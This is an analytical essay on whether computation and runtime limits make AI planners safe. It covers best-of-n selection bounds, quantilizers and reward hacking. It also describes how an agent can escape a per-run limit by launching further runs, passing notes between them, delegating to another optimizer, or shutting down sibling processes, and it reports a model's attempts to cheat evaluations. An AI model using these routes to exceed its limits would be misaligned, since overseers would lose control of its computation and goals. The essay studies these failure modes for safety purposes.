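*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares several standards for such a planner. Perfect rationality means always taking the action with the highest expected value. No agent can achieve this outside trivial environments, because choosing takes time. Calculative rationality only requires the agent to eventually find the choice that would have been right when it started deliberating. A chess program can meet this standard even if it takes 10^50 times too long to choose a move.

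The next standard, metalevel rationality, applies to the computations themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a decision should take into account the time and effort spent deliberating. In chess with a time limit for each move, a program that met this standard would examine whichever positions led it to the best move before time ran out. But finding those positions may be harder than finding the move. Chess programs that limit their own lookahead use a simple approximation to this standard. Russell and Subramanian describe the approximation as useful engineering without a theoretical basis.

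Russell and Subramanian's own standard is *bounded optimality*. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best in its environment, out of all the programs its machine can run. The designer can do the difficult comparison of programs in advance, and the agent doesn't have to justify each computation as it goes. Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct such agents for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example.

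For the city, this means comparing programs by the fifty-year results of the plans they return within an hour. One program examines all ten options in each of the first nine years and ignores everything afterwards. Another examines all ten options in each of the first five years, then chooses among only three options once for each of the nine remaining five-year periods. It examines 10^5 × 3^9 sequences, or about 2 billion, in 33 minutes. Both programs search forward by plain enumeration, but the second covers all fifty years. If its coarse treatment of the later periods is reasonably accurate, it will usually beat the nine-year program on the city's objective.

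The planner could also stop searching early. The economist Herbert Simon studied "satisficing" designs, which search until they find a solution that meets a preset standard. A satisficing program might accept the first fifty-year plan that scores above 350. This would save computation by giving up some quality, without shortening the horizon.

A result from game theory shows that a computation limit can affect behaviour over time indirectly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When two players with unlimited computation play a known number of rounds, betrayal throughout is the only equilibrium. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman about players with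 limited memory. If the number of internal states each player can have is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. The memory limit makes a long stretch of cooperation possible without making the players more short-sighted.

### Barak and Edelman on long-term strategy

In chess, more computation lets a planner search deeper, though the computation needed rises steeply with depth. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that in the real world more computation soon stops helping much. They dispute the scenario in which an AI system with long-term goals takes control from humanity. They accept for the sake of argument that such a system could exist, but argue that it would need a large advantage in long-term strategy to beat people with their own AI systems, built for short-term tasks such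 as engineering and security.

Barak and Edelman doubt that a more capable planner could have an advantage over long horizons, because events become less predictable the further ahead one looks. Sophisticated weather models are far better than simple ones for a few days, but their advantage then shrinks until every forecast drifts towards the average. Barak and Edelman expect the same of economies and politics, where many people react to one another in ways that are hard to predict. Beyond some point, even the most capable planner does no better than a simple rule of thumb. A chess program can sacrifice its queen because it can work through the replies, but they argue that elaborate trees of moves and countermoves are much less useful in business.

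This argument about the advantage of extra computation also counts against using a computation limit as a safeguard. If ten days of computing produce a fifty-year plan hardly better than the one from the first hour, then limiting the planner to one hour hardly weakens the plan.

Barak and Edelman also argue that longer horizons make training harder. Suppose a system gets feedback only after a sequence of H actions, and each action has some chance of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching any useful feedback then falls exponentially with H. If one action in ten is a dead end, about 35 percent of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only 0.5 percent of fifty-step attempts do. AlphaZero could return to any position and try another move, but nobody can return a city to an earlier state to try a different plan. If this is right, good evaluation functions for the distant future will be hard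 to learn from experience, and planners will have to rely more on search. The essay uses GPT-3 as its example of a language model, so its remarks on what training had achieved describe a much earlier generation of systems.

They also cite the cognitive test scores of Swedish men from army entrance exams. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, members of parliament about 0.7, and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to long-term leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

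This is weak evidence. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay on LessWrong pointed out that executives also need experience and other abilities, and that companies select them imperfectly. Another noted that selecting for any additional quality lowers the average score of those selected, even if intelligence helps at every level. Edelman conceded that the comparison might be the weakest part of the essay. The data also provide no evidence about a system far outside the human range.

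### Replies about chaos and about training

Vanessa Kosoy objected to the use of chaos theory. Many chaotic systems whose states stay within fixed bounds gradually lose information about their starting point and show the same long-run pattern wherever they began. But Kosoy argued that resources and technology have no such bounds on the relevant scale and that economic growth has long continued without settling into a fixed pattern, so an early difference in resources can last.

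Barak answered that one can separate a predictable component from a chaotic one. A fairly simple baseline describes the predictable component best, and the rest is noise in the long run. Complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, so the simple component determines how accurate a forecast is.

Kosoy replied that events unfold on many timescales and that the faster processes influence the slower ones. A planner can start with the slowest processes and work back to the fastest. The city, for instance, can estimate average rainfall for the 2050s and size its reservoir accordingly, even though it can't know how much rain will fall on a given day in 2060. It can then set rules for releasing water each month and leave daily decisions to the gate operators, who will have that week's forecast. A plan with branches needs even less foresight, because the city can decide what to do in a drought without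 predicting when one will come.

Barak's simple baseline is enough for this kind of planning. The exchange doesn't settle how much better a more capable planner would be at it. Kosoy shows that long-term planning is possible in a world full of chaotic detail, but not that superior computation brings a decisive advantage there. One commenter added that beating an opponent may only require being one step ahead, so even small advantages could matter in a conflict.

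Barak and Edelman's definitions also leave room for long plans. They class designing a bridge as a short-term goal, although the bridge must stand for decades, because engineers can test a design's stability before building it. Engineers can also test much of a fifty-year water plan, such as how pipes age and how much a dam will hold. The growth of the city's population is closer to the kind of question on which Barak and Edelman think elaborate strategy fails.

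In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, Sam Marks raised a related problem for the argument about training. He described a system whose only task is the short-term one of writing a plan, although the plan is meant to earn profits for years. A developer could train the system on plans written by people and give feedback on each plan as soon as it is finished, without waiting years to see how it turns out. One of the essay's authors called this an interesting middle ground, though closer to a long-term system than a short-term one, because the reward depends on predicted long-term results. Another participant observed that language models learn a good deal about how the world develops over long periods, even though they are basically trained only to predict the next word. That participant agreed that training over long horizons is harder, and that this would hold systems back at skills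 that only long-run results can test.

These replies mean that a planner can acquire a long-run evaluation function without experiencing long-run outcomes, but the function may not be accurate. A system that imitates human plans also copies human mistakes about the distant future, and immediate feedback on a written plan can only reward what looks good to the person or program judging it.

### When a computation limit is also a horizon limit

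A computation limit shortens a plan's horizon when the planner has to search forward through many options and has no shortcut for the part of the search that exceeds the limit. One shortcut is an evaluation function that reflects long-run consequences where the search stops. Another is a useful abstraction, such as planning in five-year steps or whole projects. A third is backward induction, which works only if the problem has few enough relevant states. If any one of these is available and accurate enough, the planner can cover decades within the limit.

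Chaos also shortens the useful horizon, whatever the planner's computing budget. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise allow about ten more doublings before the error reaches its old size, so they extend the forecast by only about twenty days. A tight computation limit makes the period of useful prediction only a little shorter than it would be with no limit. This applies to outcomes that depend on the chaotic details. A plan that depends mainly on averages, or that can respond to events as they happen, can have a much longer horizon than the forecast.

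Most of these conditions weaken as models improve. Chess networks trained on the results of search can already choose strong moves with little or no search. Jiang and colleagues found that a planner with better data can use a longer horizon before errors in its model outweigh the benefit. More accurate models of whole projects would also make larger steps more reliable. Faster hardware alone helps much less if the planner enumerates sequences. With ten options a year, a computer a thousand times faster adds three years to the horizon. An update that gives the same planner a good estimate of what the city's water system will be worth in 2035 could add the remaining 41 years at once, without changing the one-hour limit. Anyone who relies on that limit to keep plans short would therefore need to recheck the horizon after every model update.

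## What does a computation limit guarantee?

Limiting computation doesn't reliably shorten a plan's horizon, but limiting the number of plans examined does bound *selection strength*, which is how far the choice pushes the returned plan away from the *base distribution*. The base distribution is the spread of plans that a process would produce before any selection by the objective. Suppose a language model drafts water plans for the city, and the planner returns the draft with the highest score. The base distribution is then the spread of the model's drafts. If the planner examines one draft, it returns whatever the model happens to write, whereas if it examines a million, it returns something the model might write once in a million attempts.

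Selection strength matters for safety because an unusual plan may score well for a bad reason. One draft might supply the city until 2076 by emptying an aquifer that three other towns depend on. If such drafts are rare, a planner that examines only a few drafts will probably never find one.

### The best of n plans

In *best-of-n sampling*, the planner draws n independent plans from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest score. Let p(y) be the probability that a single draw produces the plan y. The planner can return y only if it draws y at least once, and the chance of that is at most n times p(y). Therefore

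P_n(y) ≤ n · p(y)

where P_n(y) is the probability that the planner returns y. No plan becomes more than n times as likely as it was in the base distribution, however highly the objective scores it. The same limit applies to any group of plans, such as all the catastrophic ones.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that when no two plans have the same score, the probability of selecting plan y from n draws is exactly F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n. Here F(y) is the chance that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For the highest-scoring plan, this equals 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that one draw produces that plan. This is close to n·p when n·p is small, so in that case the bound n·p is almost exact if the objective ranks a catastrophic plan first.

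The bound on probabilities leads directly to a bound on harm. Let h(y) be the harm that plan y causes, with zero as its lowest possible value. Then

E_n[h] = Σ P_n(y)·h(y) ≤ n · Σ p(y)·h(y) = n · E_1[h]

If a single draft does 50,000 worth of damage to farms downstream on average, the best of 100 drafts does at most 5 million on average. The date of the harm appears nowhere in the proof, so the bound covers a dam that fails in 2090 as well as a well that runs dry next year. The objective's horizon doesn't appear either. (Harm can't be negative here because selection could make harmful plans more common while making the beneficial ones that offset them rarer.)

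Now suppose that one draft in a billion is catastrophic.

| Plans examined | Time at a million plans a second | Highest possible chance of returning a catastrophic plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 seconds | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 seconds | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 second | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 million | 100 seconds | 1 in 10 |
| 1 billion | 17 minutes | No guarantee |

If the catastrophic plans score highest, the city's program, which examines 3.6 billion plans in its hour, will return one of them about 97 percent of the time. A language model that takes a minute to write each draft examines only 60 in an hour, so its chance of returning a catastrophic plan is below 1 in 16 million. But if the city ran 10,000 copies of that model in parallel, they would examine 600,000 drafts in the same hour. A runtime limit therefore guarantees little unless the designers also know how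 many plans the system can examine in that time.

### Measuring selection strength

Researchers usually measure selection strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of P_n(y)/p(y) over possible plans y, weighted by how often the planner returns each one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Each plan can be ranked by the share x of the base distribution that it beats. For a single draw, x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while for the best of n draws it has density n·x^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives log n from the factor n and −(n − 1)/n from the factor x^(n−1). With n = 10,000, the bound is 9.21 − 1.00, or about 8.2 nats (11.8 bits). With n = 100 million, it is 17.4 nats.

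Many papers had treated this formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most raise the probability of one output from one half to one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula, however, grows without limit as the number of samples increases. It is accurate when each output is so unlikely that the same one rarely turns up twice.

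A limit on the average divergence gives a weaker guarantee than a limit on the number of samples. Under a divergence limit of 8.2 nats, a planning process could still return the one-in-a-billion catastrophe 42 percent of the time, provided it returned the other plans in their usual proportions the rest of the time. Best-of-10,000 sampling has about the same divergence, but has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of returning the catastrophe.

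Other measures give more weight to the largest increases in probability. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) includes a bound for one such family, the Rényi divergences, whose parameter α sets that weight. As α grows without limit, the bound approaches log n, the logarithm of the same factor of n. In practice, a common way to train language models penalizes the average divergence from an earlier model, so it doesn't provide the stronger guarantee.

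### More samples, worse answers

Selection also magnifies ordinary errors in estimating a plan's value. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and some estimates are high only because they are wrong. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

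If we treat the score's squared error as the harm, the bound on harm limits how large the effect can be. If the average squared error is ε² in the base distribution, it is at most n·ε² among the plans the planner returns, so their average error is at most √n·ε. When ε is 1 percent of the scale, this limit is 10 percent of the scale with 100 samples and the entire scale with 10,000.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound how far best-of-n sampling falls short of a good comparison method. One part of their bound shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The other part is this same √n·ε, and they prove that on some problems the loss grows at about that rate. The number of samples that balances the two parts grows more slowly than the accuracy of the score. If the score's errors become a thousand times smaller,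 that number grows only about a hundredfold, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Huang and colleagues tested this on language models answering questions from GSM8K (elementary school mathematics), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and MATH (advanced mathematics). They generated 20,000 answers to each question and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. Four *reward models*, networks trained to score answers, did the selecting. These are the percentage changes in accuracy compared with an unselected answer, when Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote the answers and the reward model chose among 8,192 of them:

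| Reward model and size | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Only the smallest reward model made accuracy worse than no selection. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K by much more than the margin of error, which is about one percentage point, and on MMLU by about as much as the margin. The other three still improved accuracy at 8,192 samples, although some might have improved it more with fewer samples.

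*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports steeper declines with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the same OASST reward model and up to 512 samples. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 samples. It fell from 11.5 to 8.5 percent on MATH-500, and from 17.3 to 1.7 percent on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Because these are small models with a weak scorer, we can't infer much about the size of the declines in stronger systems, but the same problem affects any score that is less accurate on unusual answers.

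El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* that whether the decline happens at all depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the true goal, meaning how common very large gaps are. If they almost never occur, a plan with an outstanding score is usually good. If the tail is long, an outstanding score is more likely to come from a very large error, and optimizing the measure can work against the goal.

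Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, which would make the best n fairly easy to find from examples whose true quality is known. The theorem holds if true quality also changes direction at most once as the score rises, but they state it for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general. If the only good plans are those in the top 1 percent by score and those between the 40th and 60th percentiles, the chance of getting a good plan is 21 percent with one sample, 22 percent with two, 9 percent with eight and 63 percent with a hundred, so it changes direction twice. When the theorem's conclusion isn't guaranteed, a designer who stops at the first decline may stop too early, and one who sees steady improvement can't be sure that it will continue.

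### Mild optimization

*Mild optimization* means improving a plan without pushing its score as high as possible. One way to do this is to draw fewer samples, but the planner is then less likely to find a good plan. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the plans in the base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might consist of the plans people would write, weighted by how likely they are to write them.

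The plans in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so each plan's probability must be multiplied by 1/q for the total to reach 1. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so expected harm is at most 1/q times its base value. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that choosing from the top 10 percent causes at most ten times as much expected harm as following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1 percent causes at most a hundred times as much.

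A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same limit on harm as best-of-100 sampling, but its plans score higher. They beat 99.5 percent of the base distribution on average, compared with 99.0 percent for the best of 100. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit does better.

A planner can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many plans and choosing at random among the best. If it draws 10,000 and picks one of the top 100, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in a single draw. The chance of returning the one-in-a-billion catastrophe is then at most 1 in 10 million, compared with at most 1 in 100,000 if the planner uses the same amount of computing to pick the single best plan. Drawing a million plans and picking from the top 10,000 takes a hundred times more computing but leaves the bound unchanged. Designers can therefore limit selection strength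 directly, instead of relying on a shortage of computing time.

Huang and colleagues built a method on the same principle. One setting limits how much more likely any answer can become, and the user chooses the number of samples separately. Beyond a certain point, extra samples can't push the method's performance below a guaranteed level. With the OASST reward model on GSM8K, the method turned the 5.6 percent loss into a 0.9 percent gain, which is within the margin of error of zero. With the two largest reward models on GSM8K, ordinary best-of-n sampling did about as well or slightly better.

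Yu and colleagues kept the selection rule and corrected the score. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the network predicted poorly, the answer was probably unusual, so they subtracted a penalty from that answer's score. With 512 samples, this raised accuracy from 71.5 to 81.1 percent on GSM8K and from 1.7 to 11.0 percent on BigBench-Hard. Using the penalty alone gave 22.1 percent on BigBench-Hard, so choosing the most typical answer worked better there than using the reward model, with or without the penalty.

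Quantilizers are a precise form of satisficing. One objection to satisficing is that a planner could meet its preset standard by building a second system that maximizes the score. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing the decision to a maximizer would be bizarre under the base distribution. This protection weakens if people often delegate decisions to such systems, because delegation is then normal under the base distribution.

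*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee is worth having. Suppose engineers' plans cause an average of 1 million in harm that the objective doesn't count. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cause up to 10 million, so it is sure to improve on the engineers' plans only if its own score at least 9 million more. This assumes that everything missing from the objective is a harm. Carey proved that if the objective also leaves out benefits that could be arbitrarily large, while the possible harms have a maximum, either copying people or maximizing the score has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither the benefits nor the harms have a limit, only copying people has any guarantee. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* adds that the actions of people or AI systems can bring astronomical benefits or harms, which makes such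 limits hard to assume for a system with a wide range of tasks.

Carey also compared quantilizers with imitation and full optimization in three simulated games that gave the programs a misleading score. In one, a hopping robot's task was to keep moving, but the score rewarded leaning forward, so the optimizing program leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the optimizers in all three games. The strictest quantilizer did substantially better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game that met the conditions of the theoretical guarantee.

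LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Language models have made the selection step easy to build, since a program can generate a thousand drafts and choose at random among the best ten. Finding a base distribution known to be safe is much harder.

### Is the base distribution safe?

All of these bounds multiply the risk of a single draft, so using them requires knowing that risk first. If one draft in a thousand is catastrophic, the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe from sampling a thousand drafts is 1, which guarantees nothing.

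To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, engineers would have to inspect about 3 billion drafts without finding a catastrophic one. If they inspect a million and find none, they can conclude only that the rate is below about 3 in a million. The best of 10,000 drafts could then be catastrophic up to 3 percent of the time. Inspection also works only if the engineers can recognize a catastrophic plan, which is hard if its effects come decades later.

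The rate also depends on the request. A model that drafts harmless schedules for repairing pipes may draft much riskier plans for ending water shortages across a continent, particularly if most plans that would achieve something so ambitious are dangerous, as some researchers argue.

A limit on search can protect against rare errors in a score, but not against errors within easy reach. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with exact calculations on a made-up system with five possible outputs. Without selection, the average true reward is 0.3085. Selecting by a flawed score first raises it to about 0.680, but as selection gets stronger, the system concentrates on one bad output and the true reward falls towards 0.100. A more restricted search, which can shift the probabilities only a limited distance along one feature, avoids that output and ends at 0.603.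 But when the flaw in the score concerns an output closer to the base distribution, the restricted search reaches it too, and the true reward falls to 0.042, much worse than with no selection.

### Searches that learn from earlier scores

The factor of n also requires every sample to come from the base distribution, regardless of what the planner has learned from earlier samples. The samples can be correlated without affecting this factor, but the exact formula for P_n requires them to be independent. Most planning methods instead use the scores of earlier plans to decide what to examine next.

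Suppose a plan consists of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the base distribution settles each by a coin toss. The best plan has a probability of about 1 in 10^30, so a planner that picks the best of 10,000 random plans will almost certainly miss it. Another planner starts with a random plan, changes one decision at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. If each decision affects the score independently, this planner finds the best plan after 101 evaluations. Backward induction also finds it, and draws no samples at all.

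Sampling can have the same effect if the planner selects in stages. Suppose a language model writes ten versions of the first decade of the water plan, the planner keeps the best, and the model continues from there. After five decades, the planner has examined only 50 drafts, but it may have made some plans up to 10^5 times as likely as they were under the model alone. Beirami and colleagues note that selecting language-model answers block by block generally achieves similar trade-offs between reward and divergence as selecting whole answers, with a tenth of the samples. Quantilizers have the same problem when they make a series of decisions, and MIRI reports that ordinary ones perform poorly in repeated games.

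### Selection before the request

Selection can also happen in advance, during training. A trained model may find in one pass what sampling would need billions of tries to find, as with chess networks, so a limit on samples does not bound how strongly training has already selected.

*BOND* (2024) describes a way to do this deliberately. The method trains a model to produce, in a single attempt, the kind of answer that best-of-n sampling would have chosen. To judge an answer during training, it estimates what share of the original model's answers score lower.

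Suppose such training reproduces best-of-10,000 sampling perfectly. One draft from the new model can then be catastrophic up to 10,000 times as often as one from the original, or once in 100,000 drafts. If the planner now takes the best of 10,000 drafts from the new model, the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 even though the limit on samples hasn't changed. This is the same bound as if it had examined 100 million drafts from the original.

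Engineers can in principle restore the guarantee by measuring how often the new model's drafts are catastrophic, but they would have to repeat the measurement after every round of training. A model that reasons in text before answering may also compare dozens of plans and discard all but one, and under a limit of 10,000 drafts, that whole search counts as one draft. A token limit would restrict this reasoning, but it wouldn't give a bound like the factor of n, because the model can use each comparison to decide which plan to consider next.

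## Does a runtime limit hold when an agent can be run again?

A one-hour limit stops the city's program after an hour, but it doesn't stop anyone from starting the program again. The total computation used to plan the water supply then depends on how many times the program runs and what information carries over between runs. The program may save notes for its next run, or its plan may include more planning or setting up a different system with a larger computing budget.

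### Plans that begin with more planning

Suppose the program's hour is nearly over and the best plan it has found is the reservoir, which scores 400 million over fifty years. It can also consider the plan "spend another week looking for something better, then build the best plan found". If the extra week costs 1 million, and the world model gives a one in ten chance of finding a plan worth 70 million more, this plan's expected score is 400 + 7 − 1 = 406 million (ignoring the delay). The program therefore returns this plan, even though nothing in its objective rewards computing.

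The limit holds as long as engineers read the plan and have not yet agreed to start another run. If software carries out the plan automatically, it can start another run without anyone's approval, so the agent can keep running beyond the first hour.

Further runs can also divide the work. With ten options a year, a single run can search only nine full years ahead within its one-hour limit. The program could start ten more runs, one for each option in the first year, and have each search the following nine years. Together these runs would cover ten years, with none taking longer than 17 minutes. A thousand runs could cover twelve years in the same way.

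The number of runs grows quickly if each one can start others. If every run starts ten more, and this continues for five levels, a single request leads to 111,111 runs. At an hour each, they use 12.7 years of computing time, but with enough machines they finish in six hours.

### A model that suggests querying itself

Veedrac, a LessWrong user, imagined a similar case in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). The story's language model has no memory between answers, and each answer contains at most about ten seconds of human-equivalent thought. Its owner considers it safe because of these and other limitations, such as its lack of wants. The owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends online shops. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that queries the model for ideas, queries it again for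 code to implement each idea, and runs the code.

Veedrac argues that a model could give this answer without a hidden motive. Programs that query language models are a known tool, so a model trained to give good answers can suggest one just as it can suggest a shop.

The owner reads the code and doesn't run it, but Veedrac describes what might have happened if the owner had. The code could have crashed, or ordered far too many paperclips. Or one query could have returned a suggestion to measure the remaining time and pass it on to later queries. Further queries could have rewritten the original program to coordinate its parts, until one branch stored its results in a database and shut down the others. The model would have been no more intelligent than before, and no single answer would have taken longer than ten seconds. At ten seconds each, forty hours of thought takes 14,400 answers, but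 they amount to a week's work only if later answers can build on earlier ones.

One commenter objected that Veedrac had started from an intuition and then phrased it as an argument. The commenter found the post "more like a story than an argument" and too abstract to criticize in detail. They also thought it misleading to separate planning from agency, because agents have to keep thinking while they carry out a plan. Veedrac replied that the program in the story does choose its actions step by step, but that finding a good next action is still a different ability from carrying it out. The commenter admitted to not having read the post carefully, but maintained both concerns.

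The first criticism is a fair one to make of the second half of the story, where a series of improvements must all work and Veedrac gives no probability for any of them. It is weaker against the first half, which only requires a model that can write a few lines of code. The first half is enough to show that limiting each answer doesn't limit the program that collects the answers.

One commenter asked how a model without any conception of itself could work out that it was part of a larger agent. Veedrac answered that earlier queries could write prompts describing the whole system and its goal. A model that writes sensible continuations would then take that description into account. Another commenter asked how one branch could shut down the others. Veedrac explained that they all run on the same machine with the same permissions, so an ordinary command is enough. Separate permissions would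 therefore have blocked that step.

A commenter also disputed the moral that strong optimization makes dangerous options available and agents merely put them into effect. The commenter's counterexample was measuring a piece of wood to atomic precision, which produces only a harmless number on paper. Veedrac thought that result was safe because a measurement leaves so little freedom in what the answer can be, while a plan for getting paperclips leaves far more.

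### Notes passed from run to run

With backward induction, an agent can spread a long computation over many short runs by passing a short note from each run to the next. Suppose a rule limits every run to 1,000 evaluations, just enough to plan one year when the water system has 100 possible states. The first run plans 2076 and leaves its decisions and a note of 100 values, which the second run uses to plan 2075. After fifty runs, the city has the same optimal plan through 2076 that a single longer run would have produced, even though each run planned only one year.

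A limit on the size of the notes passed between runs would help in some cases. With ten billion states, the city would need about 1,390 one-hour runs and a note of ten billion values. But other searches need very little memory. A planner that improves a plan of 100 yes-or-no decisions one decision at a time can stop after any evaluation and resume in the next run, provided it passes on the current plan, its score and the position it has reached, in a note hardly longer than the plan. So a city that erases the program's memory every week, but asks it to improve last week's plan, preserves most of the earlier search.

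In September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed a limit of this kind with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo imagined an agent that could do scientific experiments for a few hours or days but would lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because its training had never taught it to use long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that one obvious precaution is to limit the attention window, the stretch of earlier material a model can draw on at once, and to raise the limit slowly and no further than the task requires. He did not think such precautions would be enough even in combination, partly because he considered some of the work dangerous in itself.

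Yudkowsky also pointed out that the window could fail, because anything in it or in the model's internal state that depends on earlier events can leak information about them. He thought such leaks might sometimes be tolerable, depending on how powerful the rest of the system was.

A summary is the simplest way to carry work past the limit. If a model can read 4,000 tokens at once and each window begins with a 500-token summary of the work so far, it still has 3,500 tokens for new work. The summary can preserve a decision made a hundred windows earlier.

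Ngo expected that developers could also shorten an agent's attention span without an explicit limit, by training it on tasks where a longer span doesn't help. As Yudkowsky remembered it, the language model Transformer-XL had trained with a window of about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase and said he would be only a little surprised by a hundredfold one. The span used in training therefore doesn't reliably show the longest span a model can handle.

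A commenter on Veedrac's story raised the same issue, noting that a language model can copy important details forward before they drop out of its context window. Veedrac replied that the ability is not enough, because a model trained to predict ordinary text would have been penalized for doing so. That may be true of a model trained only on prediction, but it offers no protection when someone instructs the model to keep notes.

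### Plans that set up another planner

A planner can also hand the work to another system. The instruction "rent 10,000 machines for a week and run this optimizer" is about as short as "rent one machine for a minute", but carrying it out would provide 1.68 million hours of computing. The city's program can write either instruction well within its one-hour limit.

Forbidding a planner to run itself doesn't prevent it from getting around a runtime limit. In Veedrac's essay, the owner tells the model not to call itself, and the model suggests getting another model to write the program instead.

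Delegation can also change the objective. Suppose the city scores its program only on next month's water deliveries, and the program recommends hiring an outside system to manage the pumps. If that system's objective covers fifty years, it may cut deliveries in the second month to save groundwater for the 2060s. A commenter on Veedrac's story made a similar point, that the system that emerges at the end need not have the goals of the system that led to it. The first system's computation budget and consequence horizon don't apply to the second unless someone sets them there too.

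### What METR's time horizon measures

Developers now normally run language models as agents by querying them repeatedly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests each model inside a *scaffold*, a program that gives the model tools and manages its use of them over many steps. Veedrac's model had to propose a loop of repeated queries, but developers now supply one from the start.

METR's best-known metric, the *50 percent time horizon*, measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent can work without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

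METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50 percent. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a task that takes people two hours in twenty minutes. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it doesn't publish exact agent times because they vary greatly with the setup and the company running the model.

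On some tasks, an agent succeeds every time or fails every time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Simply running the agent again would therefore help only on the tasks with mixed results, and only if someone could recognize the successful attempt.

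METR also distinguishes a long task from many short ones. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people or agents could each take one. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. A limit on each run restricts work like debugging, unless the runs pass on notes, but does little to restrict work that people can divide into independent pieces.

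### The latest values

The longest horizons are hard to measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents new evidence and includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal attributes these figures to the news site The Information, so they are second-hand.

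The human times are another source of uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of one forty-hour week could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

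The results also depend on the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

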